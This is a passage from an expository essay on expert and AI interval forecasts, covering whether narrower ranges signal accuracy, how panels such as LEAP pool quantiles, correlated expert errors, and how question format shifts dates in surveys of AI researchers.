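| Coverage with the bias | 36% | 86% |
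| Average error without the bias | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Average error with the bias | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Without the bias, the average errors of the narrow and wide intervals would be in a ratio of 1 to 4. With it, the ratio is 2.0 to 3.6, and the chance that the wider interval has the larger error falls from 84% to 66%. The narrow interval's midpoint is still closer to the truth on average, but the interval now contains the truth much less often than the wide one does.

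Bias can reverse the order of the average errors if it is larger on the questions with narrow ranges. A bias of the same size on every question can only bring the average errors closer together. If the first estimate were too low by 5 and the second had no bias, the average errors would be 5.0 and 3.2, and the reader would do better to trust the wider range. This may well happen when experts feel surest about a subject that is changing faster than any of them realise, as it has with some AI researchers.

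When several experts answer the same question, an event that none of them foresaw has the same effect as a shared bias. It moves the true value away from all their estimates at once, and can hide real differences in what they knew.

### Whether wider ranges go with larger errors

The longest record comes from economics. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen professional forecasters about U.S. growth and inflation in the current year and the next. They divide 100% probability among several bins, such as growth between 1% and 2%. In *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) used the answers from 1982 to 2022 to estimate each forecaster's full probability distribution, and took its standard deviation as the forecaster's stated uncertainty. A larger standard deviation means a wider range at any given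 probability level.

They kept two questions apart. One was whether the stated uncertainty was the right size on average, which is close to asking about coverage. The other was whether errors grew when stated uncertainty grew, which is the question about ranking. For the ranking they estimated

$$\ln |\text{error}| = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{stated uncertainty})$$

If $\beta_1$ is 1, the typical error doubles when the stated uncertainty doubles. If it is 0, the stated uncertainty is unrelated to the size of the error. Values in between give a weak ranking. At 0.3, a forecast with twice the stated uncertainty has a typical error only about 23% larger.

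The result depended on the horizon, the time between the forecast and the end of the year being forecast. *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro's account of the work on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the estimates of $\beta_1$ for growth more than five quarters ahead were small and not significantly different from zero. For inflation, they were between 0.2 and 0.5 at longer horizons. At horizons of three quarters or less, the estimates did not differ significantly from 1 for either growth or inflation.

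These figures mix comparisons between forecasters with changes in each forecaster's answers over time. The changes over time bear on ranking questions, because they compare the same person's forecasts for different years. Bassetti and colleagues found the same pattern after removing lasting differences between forecasters. When a forecaster was more uncertain than usual, their errors were proportionally larger at short horizons but no larger than usual at horizons beyond a year. Average uncertainty did not rise before recessions, except for the COVID crisis. Del Negro concludes that forecasters can recognise a turbulent period they are already in but can't anticipate one.

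In these data, the widths largely failed to rank estimates by reliability where coverage was poor, although in theory the ranking can survive poor coverage. At long horizons, the forecasters tended to be overconfident (though the estimates are imprecise, especially for inflation), and their stated uncertainty barely ranked growth forecasts by reliability. At short horizons, they were slightly underconfident, and the ranking was good. The widths may therefore be least informative in the cases where someone turns to them because coverage is poor.

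The good short-run result depends on which estimate is used to measure error. Forecasters give a single best guess as well as their probabilities, and the two can differ. Bassetti and colleagues measured errors from the mean of each forecaster's distribution. When they used the single best guess instead, the link between uncertainty and error vanished at short horizons, where the best guesses were more accurate than the means. A reader who uses a forecaster's probabilities to judge the reliability of the best guess may therefore get no useful ranking.

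The researchers estimated $\beta_1$ separately for each horizon, which makes the test stricter. Forecasters are generally more uncertain about next year than about this year, and they also make larger errors. If the horizons were pooled, the widths would rank the forecasts fairly well, but mainly by horizon, which the reader could see anyway. Widths are useful only if they add information beyond such obvious differences.

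Two studies from 2026 allow a comparison with AI forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and the models predicted the results with 80% intervals. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all published after the knowledge cut-off dates of the models tested on them. Vivalt converted the effects to standard deviations, which put test scores and incomes on a common scale, and sorted the questions into five groups by interval width. Groups with wider intervals generally had larger errors.

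This supports ranking questions by width, but mostly where coverage was already good. Five of the models had coverage between 75% and 83%, and only GPT-5.1, at 65%, fell clearly short of 80%. Part of the ranking may also have been easy. The models had to predict the reported result, which is noisier in a small study than in a large one, so a forecaster could have got some of the order right from the planned number of participants alone. Vivalt notes that a wide interval can reflect this noise as well as doubt about the true effect.

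In the other study, intervals widened without containing the truth more often. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 models to predict how a given change would affect the performance of a machine learning system, in 144 cases drawn from 24 datasets. The models were given a description of the experiment, either alone or with a card meant to explain what the change should do, though more than half of the cards were empty. With the card, the 80% intervals were 21% wider on average, but coverage went from 51.4% to 49.3%.

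If the errors followed a bell curve, making every interval 21% wider should have raised coverage from 51% to about 60%. The confidence interval for the actual change in coverage runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. The shortfall was larger in an earlier test with artificial tasks, where explanations doubled the average width of intervals for accuracy, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59% to 61%. Doubling every interval should have raised it to about 90%. Either most of the extra width went to intervals that already contained the true value, or the errors grew too.

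Ning and colleagues compared forecasts of the same experiments under different conditions, so their result doesn't contradict Vivalt's. It shows that what a forecaster reads can change the widths without a matching change in accuracy. Widths from two sets of forecasts are comparable only if the forecasters worked from similar material and answered in the same format. The same caution applies to people, whose ranges also change with the format.

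### Whether the narrower range comes from the better-informed expert

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions concerned the university, such as the percentage of students from San Diego, and half concerned the technology industry, such as Apple's share of the market for operating systems. Each group served as experts on one subject and novices on the other, so if one group gave narrower ranges on both subjects, that difference would cancel out when experts were compared with novices.

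Half of the questions asked for percentages. On these, the experts gave narrower ranges than the novices, with midpoints closer to the truth. The narrower widths reduced coverage almost as much as the closer midpoints raised it, so the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%.

The other questions asked for quantities such as IBM's revenue or the number of students enrolled. The experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, and their coverage was higher, at 43% against 36%. But expertise no longer narrowed the ranges. The students gave narrower ranges than the professionals on both subjects. On the technology industry, the students were the novices and made larger errors, so choosing the group with the narrower ranges would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

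McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers was the cause. The average answer to the technology questions was over 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university questions, and people who know little about numbers that large may find it hard to make a range wide enough. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is correct, ranking experts by width would be less useful in practice, because many questions that people put to experts, like the technology questions, have no upper limit.

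Even the result for percentages does not justify picking the narrower of two individual ranges. The researchers compared group averages and cancelled out differences in boldness between the groups, and a reader who has only two experts' answers to one question cannot do either.

Earlier studies give mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues note that Yaniv and Foster found narrower ranges among people whose midpoints were closer to the truth, though all of them were novices. Önkal and colleagues found that professional forecasters of exchange rates made better single predictions than amateurs, but the two groups' 90% ranges did not differ in width.

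The American economic forecasters offer a larger test because dozens of them answer the same question at the same time. Their stated uncertainty about growth differs greatly, with a standard deviation usually below 1 percentage point for the most confident and often above 2 for the least confident. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, also found large differences between forecasters in the euro area.

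If differences of that size reflected knowledge, the least confident American forecasters should have made errors at least twice as large. But at long horizons, forecasters who were more uncertain about growth than others in the same survey did not make larger errors. At short horizons, the relationship between stated uncertainty and error size was closer, though still not quite one-to-one. For inflation, it was far from one-to-one at long horizons and became one-to-one only for forecasts less than two quarters ahead.

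Most of the error in a two-year growth forecast probably comes from events that no forecaster foresaw and that affect all the forecasts alike. Well-calibrated forecasters would allow for such events, so their ranges would all be wide and about the same width. The large differences in width at that horizon must therefore come mostly from something else, such as boldness or habit. Bassetti and colleagues also tested whether their imprecise estimates of each forecaster's uncertainty could have hidden a real relationship. They gave the least precise estimates less weight, and the results barely changed.

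A much smaller study found no consistent relationship between width and error. In *Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?*, Kenyeres, Abonyi and Kummer (2025) collected ranges for nine percentages describing a plant where workers sort waste by hand. They call the ten participants experts, but all were students in a classroom. For each percentage, the researchers correlated the ten widths with the ten errors. The correlation was positive for only about half of the percentages. It was strong for one, moderately positive for two and moderately negative for two.

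With only ten people, a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction will appear about a quarter of the time by chance, so the individual results mean little. Taken together, the mixture of signs is roughly what one would expect if width were unrelated to knowledge, though the same ten students supplied all nine results. (The published formula for the error also uses half the width of the range where the text describes its midpoint, which is probably a misprint.)

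Kenyeres and colleagues mainly wanted to know how to combine ranges. They compared two methods, using the ranges 1 to 3, 1 to 4 and 3.5 to 4.5 as an example. The first method spreads each person's probability evenly over their range and averages the results. It rates 4.25 as more plausible than 2, because the only range containing 4.25 is narrow and so has its probability concentrated there. The second method counts how many ranges contain each value, so it favours 2, which is in two ranges, over 4.25, which is in one. Even a plain average of probability distributions therefore gives narrow ranges more influence over where the peak lies.

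The researchers scored the methods, though, by the mean of each combined curve. In the averaging method, this is the average of the midpoints, 2.83 in this example. In the voting method, wide ranges cover more values and so pull the mean toward their midpoints, which gives about 2.58. As the arithmetic would lead us to expect, the averaging method did better where wider ranges had larger errors, and the voting method where they had smaller ones. An analyst who doesn't yet know the errors therefore has no way to choose between the methods.

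### Weighting experts by width

Some analysts nevertheless weight people's answers by the width of their intervals, especially for panels with no seed questions. The software function *IntervalWAgg* does this because, according to its documentation, width may indicate certainty and "arguably" accuracy. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, tested weights of this kind on three datasets, along with weights based on factors such as people's reasoning, prior knowledge and willingness to change their minds. Most of the methods performed very similarly, and most did better than a simple average or median.

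This is weak support for using width. If weights based on different traits all do about equally well, the improvement may have little to do with narrow ranges in particular. The experts were also estimating the probabilities of events and gave bounds around each probability, which have no clear test. If someone puts the chance of an event between 60% and 80%, the event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome lies inside the range. Results from such questions may not carry over to dates and quantities.

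For quantities, the best comparison comes from the version of Cooke's classical model that gives experts less weight on questions where their ranges are wide. This version had only a weak advantage over fixed weights, and it uses the widths only after seed questions have removed or reduced the influence of badly calibrated experts. Without seed questions, a panel that weighted experts by width could give the most weight to someone who knows little but states narrow ranges.

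An analyst can reduce the effect of boldness by comparing each range with the same expert's other ranges. Suppose one expert's ranges are usually 20 years wide and another's are usually 5, and both give a 10-year range on a new question. The first is more confident than usual and the second less. Both experts must have answered the same set of other questions for this comparison to work, since an expert who had mostly answered hard ones would look bold on an ordinary one. The analyst still can't tell from this comparison which expert knows more in general.

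### When to use the order, and why it gives no probability

The evidence supports ranking one forecaster's answers by the width of their ranges when the questions are similar, the format is the same and the outcomes are less than a year away. The widths also need to differ by at least a factor of two, because otherwise luck will decide most comparisons. For forecasts more than a year ahead, the record of economic forecasts gives little reason to rely on widths unless the forecaster has a track record at that horizon. A suspected bias that is large compared with the narrower ranges is a reason not to treat their midpoints as much more accurate than those of the wide ranges.

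Ranking experts by the width of their ranges on a single question has much weaker support. If another researcher gave a range for the arrival of human-level AI half as wide as Bengio's, the width alone would be no reason to prefer it. The researcher's record on seed questions would be a reason, particularly if their ranges on those questions had been narrower than Bengio's and their errors smaller.

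Even when width ranks estimates reliably, the ranking does not give the probability that a particular range contains the truth. Multiplying all of an expert's widths by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged but can change coverage to almost any value. For example, if the ranges are a tenth of the proper width, coverage is 13%.

A narrower range isn't more likely to contain the truth. If an expert has scaled all the ranges correctly, each is equally likely to contain it. People easily confuse a range's narrowness with its chance of being right. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict how the participants had done on the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth, but they also expected about 75% of those ranges to contain the truth, when 44% did.

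To get a probability from a range's width, a reader must know how often ranges of that width contain the truth. For statistical confidence intervals, Lee adds that this rate must not depend on the true value, which nobody knows. An analyst could sort an expert's past ranges into narrow, medium and wide groups and calculate each group's coverage. But estimating coverage to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 100 independent questions per group, far more than panels usually answer.

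## Whose uncertainty a panel's range describes

Most published forecasts from expert panels give one range for the whole panel. A panel has no single belief, so the analyst has to build that range from the members' answers. Analysts do this in three ways, and one way can produce a range several times as wide as another.

### Three ranges from the same answers

Suppose five panelists forecast a percentage, and each spreads probability evenly over an interval. An analyst wants a 50% range, which runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile.

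| Panelist | Possible values | 25% quantile | Best estimate | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4–20 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| C | 10–30 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| D | 20–60 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 50–90 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

One option is to take the median of the five lower bounds and the median of the five upper bounds, which gives a range of 15 to 25.

Another is to ignore the panelists' own ranges and line up their best estimates. The middle half of those runs from 12 to 40.

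The analyst can also average the five panelists' probability distributions into a pooled distribution and take its middle half. All of A's probability and a quarter of B's lie below 8, so the pooled probability below 8 is 1.25/5, or 25%. All of A's, B's and C's probability and three-quarters of D's lie below 50, so the pooled probability below 50 is 3.75/5, or 75%. The pooled range is therefore 8 to 50.

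All three ranges have the same central estimate, 20, but the pooled range is more than four times as wide as the median bounds. A second panel, whose five members all answer exactly like C, shows what each range leaves out:

| | Panel A–E | Five panelists like C |
|---|---|---|
| Median bounds | 15–25 | 15–25 |
| Middle half of best estimates | 12–40 | 20–20 |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 8–50 | 15–25 |

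The median bounds are the same for a panel that agrees completely and a panel that agrees on almost nothing. The spread of best estimates shrinks to a point when everyone agrees, however unsure they all are. Only the pooled range reflects both the panelists' disagreement and their own doubts. It is also the only range to which they assign an average probability of 50%. Panelists A to E assign an average of 19% to the range 15–25 and 38% to 12–40.

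### How LEAP reports its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey about AI that reports all three ranges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds. The panel, known as LEAP, had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each question has written rules for settling it, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. On most questions about quantities, panelists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

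One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median best estimate was 18%, and the three ranges were:

| Range | Result |
|---|---|
| Median 25% and 75% quantiles | 9–28% |
| Middle half of best estimates | 9–30% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% |

Murphy and colleagues warn that the 9–28% range "cannot be interpreted as a typical confidence interval". The 9, the 18 and the 28 may come from three different experts, and perhaps nobody on the panel gave that range. The range would not shrink if LEAP recruited ten times as many people, whereas a confidence interval for an average would. Because it lies wholly inside the pooled range, the experts on average gave it less than a 50% chance of containing the answer.

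Unlike the other two ranges, the pooled range depends on an assumption about the shape of each expert's distribution. Three quantiles don't determine a whole distribution, so the researchers fit a smooth curve to each expert's answers and then average the curves, as older surveys of AI researchers also do. The experts gave no quantiles below 25% or above 75%, and the researchers caution that the results may be less reliable there. The choice of curve has fairly little effect on the pooled middle half, but it would heavily affect a 90% range from the same pool.

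### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The law of total variance splits the spread of a pooled distribution into two parts. If $Y$ is the quantity and $I$ is a panelist picked at random, then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid I)] + \text{Var}(\text{E}[Y \mid I])$$

The total variance is the average of the panelists' own variances, which measures their uncertainty, plus the variance of their mean forecasts, which measures their disagreement. For panelists A to E, these are 65 and 559, so disagreement makes up 90% of the total.

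In LEAP, the variance was split much more evenly between the experts' individual uncertainty and their disagreement with one another. On the work-hours question, uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement for 47%. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, the figures were 49% and 51%. Disagreement accounted for a larger share at longer horizons. For work hours in 2025, it made up only 35% of the variance. The total variance was also much smaller for 2025, with a pooled standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 22 for 2030.

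The split between the experts' disagreement and their own stated uncertainty gives a rough idea of how much a reader could gain by finding out which experts to trust. If disagreement is 51% of the variance, removing all of it would reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%, because the other 49% would remain.

These shares are accurate only if the experts' stated ranges are the right width. If every range should be twice as wide, the uncertainty term is four times too small, and its true share is nearly 80% instead of 49%. When experts' ranges are too narrow, the panel's uncertainty will therefore seem to come mainly from disagreement, even if shared ignorance is the larger problem.

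Disagreement can have several sources. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, wanted to know whether economists disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists for the probability of each. They also asked for 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of economic outcomes, overall and assuming rapid progress. From these answers they calculated what each economist's forecasts implied if progress is slow or moderate.

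They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters of economic growth:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (± 0.9) | 2.0% (± 0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (± 0.9) | 2.4% (± 0.6) |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. In the pool, the average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A contributes four-fifths of that chance, so A's growth forecast gets four-fifths of the weight in the pooled mean under rapid progress. That mean is 7.6%, against 2.24% otherwise. The gap between the scenarios produces a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or about 5.4, which is 89% of the total variance of 6.0. Each forecaster's own doubt about which scenario will happen accounts for 78% of the total, and the forecasters' different probabilities for rapid progress account for 11%. Within the scenarios, the forecasters'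 own uncertainty adds 8% and their different growth forecasts add 3%.

The real economists' forecasts of growth over the five years to 2030 looked nothing like this:

| Source of variance | Invented pair | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the chance of each scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

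Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI rather than its pace. This contradicts an earlier argument by Cunningham, who attributed the disagreement to different expectations about AI itself.

The economists disagreed about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Those differences hardly affect the growth forecasts because most economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to annual growth. The method also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts any disagreement about which of those two is coming in the "within a scenario" rows. People may also have understood "rapid progress" differently, which the method would count as disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge this last problem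 but, based on the written explanations, think it had little effect.

A panel's range also depends on who is on the panel. The economists' median 10% and 90% quantiles for growth to 2030 were 1.0% and 4.0%, and their pooled distribution ran from 0.73% to 4.56% between the same quantiles. When LEAP asked its own economists the same question in February 2026, their median quantiles were 0.6% and 5.0%, a range nearly 50% wider than the first group's median range. Both groups were economists and had the same median forecast, 2.5%. Timing may explain some of the difference, since most of the first survey took place earlier.

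### What pooling does to coverage

Pooling widens ranges, which made up for much of the experts' overprecision in Cooke's studies. If the experts are already calibrated, pooling makes the combined range too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that pooling tends to increase spread. They build on earlier results, including Hora's proof that averaging two different calibrated distributions always gives an uncalibrated one.

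Two experts who know different things could do better together than either does alone, but averaging their distributions can't combine what they know. Suppose a total is the sum of three independent parts, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One expert knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Both experts are calibrated, with 90% intervals 47 units wide. Someone who knew both parts could give a calibrated 90% interval only 33 units wide. Averaging the experts' distributions instead produces a 90% interval that is wider than either expert's, at 51 units on average, and contains the truth about 96% of the time.

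| 90% interval | Coverage if both experts are calibrated | Coverage if both state intervals half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's | 90% | 59% |
| Average of the two experts' bounds | 94% | 66% |
| Pooled distribution | 96% | 77% |

The last column is closer to the experts described in earlier sections. Pooling helps most there, but coverage is still well below 90%, because two overprecise experts differ too little to make up for their narrow ranges.

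An analyst who knows how well calibrated the experts are can adjust for this. The spread-adjusted pool, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews, multiplies the spread of each expert's distribution by a factor $c$ before averaging. The factor should be below 1 for calibrated or underconfident experts and at least 1 for overconfident ones. In the example above, the factor that gives the pool the right variance on average would be about 0.7 if the experts were calibrated and about 1.4 if their intervals were half as wide as they should be. Choosing the factor requires a record of past forecasts, as any widening correction does.

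LEAP's researchers did not build their pool to be calibrated. Murphy and colleagues note that the pooling method isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and Karger and colleagues add that methods designed for calibration would remove the disagreement they wanted to measure. The 7.3–34.6% range describes what the experts believe and doesn't establish how often such ranges contain the truth.

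### Averaging the bounds instead

An analyst can also average the experts' quantiles. If one expert's 90% interval for a date is 2030–2040 and another's is 2060–2070, the averaged interval is 2045–2055. If both experts' distributions are bell curves, each expert gives that decade less than a 0.1% chance of containing the date. Pooling the two distributions instead gives an interval of 2031–2069, which preserves the disagreement but also includes the middle years that both experts consider very unlikely.

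Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, show that the two methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. They tested both on American forecasters' predictions of growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better when the pool was too wide, as one would expect, but also when it was too narrow. They suggest that the shape of the resulting distribution can make up for its narrowness.

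Evidence from a wider range of subjects is much less favourable. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* applies the method to 49 studies of expert judgement and finds that it narrows the distributions but worsens calibration. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged quantiles as miscalibrated in 28 of the studies, compared with the two or three rejections expected by chance alone. Economic forecasters may disagree less than the experts in those studies, because they mostly work from the same published data. Averaging away disagreement does less harm when there is little of it. For a panel as divided as LEAP's, the 49 studies are probably the better guide.

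Using medians instead of averages limits the influence of extreme answers. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median, at each value, of the experts' probabilities that the outcome falls below it. Under certain conditions, this is the same as taking the median of the experts' answers for each quantile, which is how LEAP arrived at 9–28%. The method is better calibrated than pooling if the experts are independent and well calibrated, but panels rarely meet either condition.

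### What intervals alone can guarantee

A reader may want only a single best forecast from a panel's intervals. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, work out how to get one when the analyst doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. They assume honest, perfectly rational experts and a quantity with known limits, which they rescale to 0 and 1. They measure how much the squared error of each rule for combining the intervals exceeds that of an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know, and look for the rule that keeps this excess smallest in the worst case.

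Without further assumptions, no rule for combining the experts' reports has a better worst case than ignoring them and always answering 0.5. For example, the outcome might be 1 if two coins land differently and 0 if they match, with each expert seeing only one coin. Each expert thinks the chances are even, so each reports an interval from 0 to 1. The two coins together determine the outcome, but the experts' reports are the same whichever outcome occurs.

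Song and colleagues therefore assume that an expert's information is worth no more when the analyst already has more information from other experts. The best rule then averages the midpoints of the intervals and moves the result toward 0.5. But it beats always answering 0.5 only if the intervals' stated level is below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of experts. That limit is 71% for two experts, 50% for four and 10% for a hundred, so 80% intervals are too wide for a panel of any size.

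Wide intervals fail this test because experts with very different views can give the same one. If the outcome must be 0 or 1, every expert whose probability for 1 is between 10% and 90% gives the same 80% interval, from 0 to 1. Very narrow intervals also lose information, because they don't distinguish an expert who leans slightly towards one outcome from one who is nearly certain of it. The best probability level for the intervals is about 37% for two experts and 17% for ten.

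These guarantees are for the worst case and are not a reason to ignore real panels. If a hundred experts report medians, for example, the safest rule gives their average a weight of 1% and the middle of the scale a weight of 99%. Song and colleagues have not tested their rules on actual forecasts, and their proof does not establish the coverage of a combined interval. The proof does show that a panel's intervals can leave out much of what its members know, which is a reason to collect medians and written explanations as well.

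### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The spread of experts' best estimates measures only how far the experts differ from one another. A bias they all share leaves the spread unchanged, so the estimates can be close together and still be far from the true value.

Suppose $n$ experts make errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If the errors average zero over many questions, the standard deviation of the panel average's error is

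$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

while the experts' estimates on any one question will have a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For a hundred experts with a $\sigma$ of 10:

| Correlation of errors | Spread of best estimates | Error of the panel average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

The panel in the bottom row agrees most closely and has the least accurate average. Its members are no less accurate than those of the other panels, but their errors no longer cancel out. A reader who took the spread of 3.2 as the likely error would underestimate that error by a factor of three.

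When experts learn from the same sources, their errors become correlated. LEAP gives all its panelists the same background and past figures for each question, which helps them understand it but also gives them a common starting point. On the work-hours question, they saw a figure of 2% for the share of hours that AI already assisted. A later version of the study behind that figure put the share at about 4.1%. If the low starting point pulled the forecasts down, it pulled them all down together, and none of the three ranges would show it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a similar shared error, in which scores on AI tests rose faster than most of the panel's forecasters expected.

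The growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected show how agreement can arise without much independent evidence. The median forecasts for 2030 from economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public all fell between 2.4% and 2.5%, close to the recent growth rate of 2.4%. Many of the economists said they expected little change because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Each economist who repeats this argument adds little to what the first one said, even if the argument is good. The agreement would deserve more trust if the four groups had reached 2.5% from different evidence than if they had all started from the recent growth rate.

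The number of experts is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a panel provides. If experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average of $n$ experts is as accurate as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If the errors of LEAP's 339 experts had a correlation of 0.5 on some question, their average would be about as accurate as that of two independent experts.

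## How question format moves the ranges in AI milestone surveys

Question wording is another possible source of shared error, because everyone on a panel usually answers the same version. Researchers can detect this error only by giving different versions to different people. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this four times since 2016 in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

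### The survey and its two formats

Grace's team surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, drawing on two venues until 2022 and six from 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 respondents in the 2016 round, 21% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports response rates of 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives that round's response rate as 10%.

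Every round asks about two events that sound almost the same: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (the tasks question), and machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers (the occupations question). Both questions include an instruction to consider what is feasible, not what society will adopt.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probability format, they say how many years it will take until the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. These answers are quantiles, and the outer two bound an 80% interval. In the fixed-year format, they give the probability that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). Each respondent is randomly assigned one format for the whole survey.

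The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that many questions involve substantial uncertainty and asks respondents to "just give us your current best guesses". The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. Respondents therefore have some reason to give the kind of informative guess that Yaniv and Foster described, and little time to work out careful probabilities.

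### Two similar questions with very different answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probability format, the median answers, in years from the survey, were these:

| Event | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 40 | 70 | 100 |

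Counted from 2023, the 80% range is 2028–2073 for tasks and 2063–2123 for occupations. The two ranges overlap by only ten years. Their central estimates are 50 years apart, more than the 45-year width of the range for tasks.

Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. But in all four rounds it was more than 50 years later. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

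| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast for tasks moved 19 years earlier. Switching from one question to the other within the same round changes the forecast by about three times that much or more.

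The first table gives median bounds, which don't show how much respondents disagreed. Individual answers varied so much that the two groups overlapped far more than the median ranges suggest. The middle 70% of respondents put the 50% date for tasks between 7 and 50 years away, and for occupations between 20 and 200 years away.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two formats produce different dates for the same event. When respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median answers for tasks were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Those asked to name a year gave 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, half as long in each case.

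For occupations, the formats can be compared at only one point. Respondents asked for a probability gave a median of 10% within 50 years, while those asked for a year put the 10% chance at 40 years, so asking for a probability made the time to a 10% chance a quarter longer.

The effect can be strong, as in another of the survey's questions, about when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. Half of the people asked how likely this was by 2043 gave a probability of 50% or more. Of the people asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043.

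Grace and colleagues calculate that the combined 2023 forecast for tasks reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability format and 34 years in the fixed-year format. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected the event 11 years sooner than everyone else, a smaller difference than the 17 years between formats.

In the fixed-year format, respondents assess dates that somebody else chose. For tasks, this format seems to have moved the forecast later without making people less sure of it, at least between 10% and 50%. The median answers take 30 years to climb from 10% to 50%, compared with 15 in the other format. In both formats, though, the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date, so the spread is the same relative to the waiting time. One might have expected the fixed-year format to bring out more uncertainty, because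 people are often less overconfident when they judge ranges than when they produce them. Nobody yet knows which format is more accurate.

The fixed-year format also leaves the upper end of the range unmeasured. For tasks, the median probability is only 50% by the last year in the question, so an analyst who wants the 90% date has to extrapolate. AI Impacts fits gamma distributions to the answers. A gamma distribution that passes through 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 reaches 90% after about 105 years, while a lognormal distribution through the same two points takes 160 years. Both curves fit the remaining answer, 30% at 20 years, about equally well, so there is little basis for choosing between them.

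### What a range means if rewording can move it

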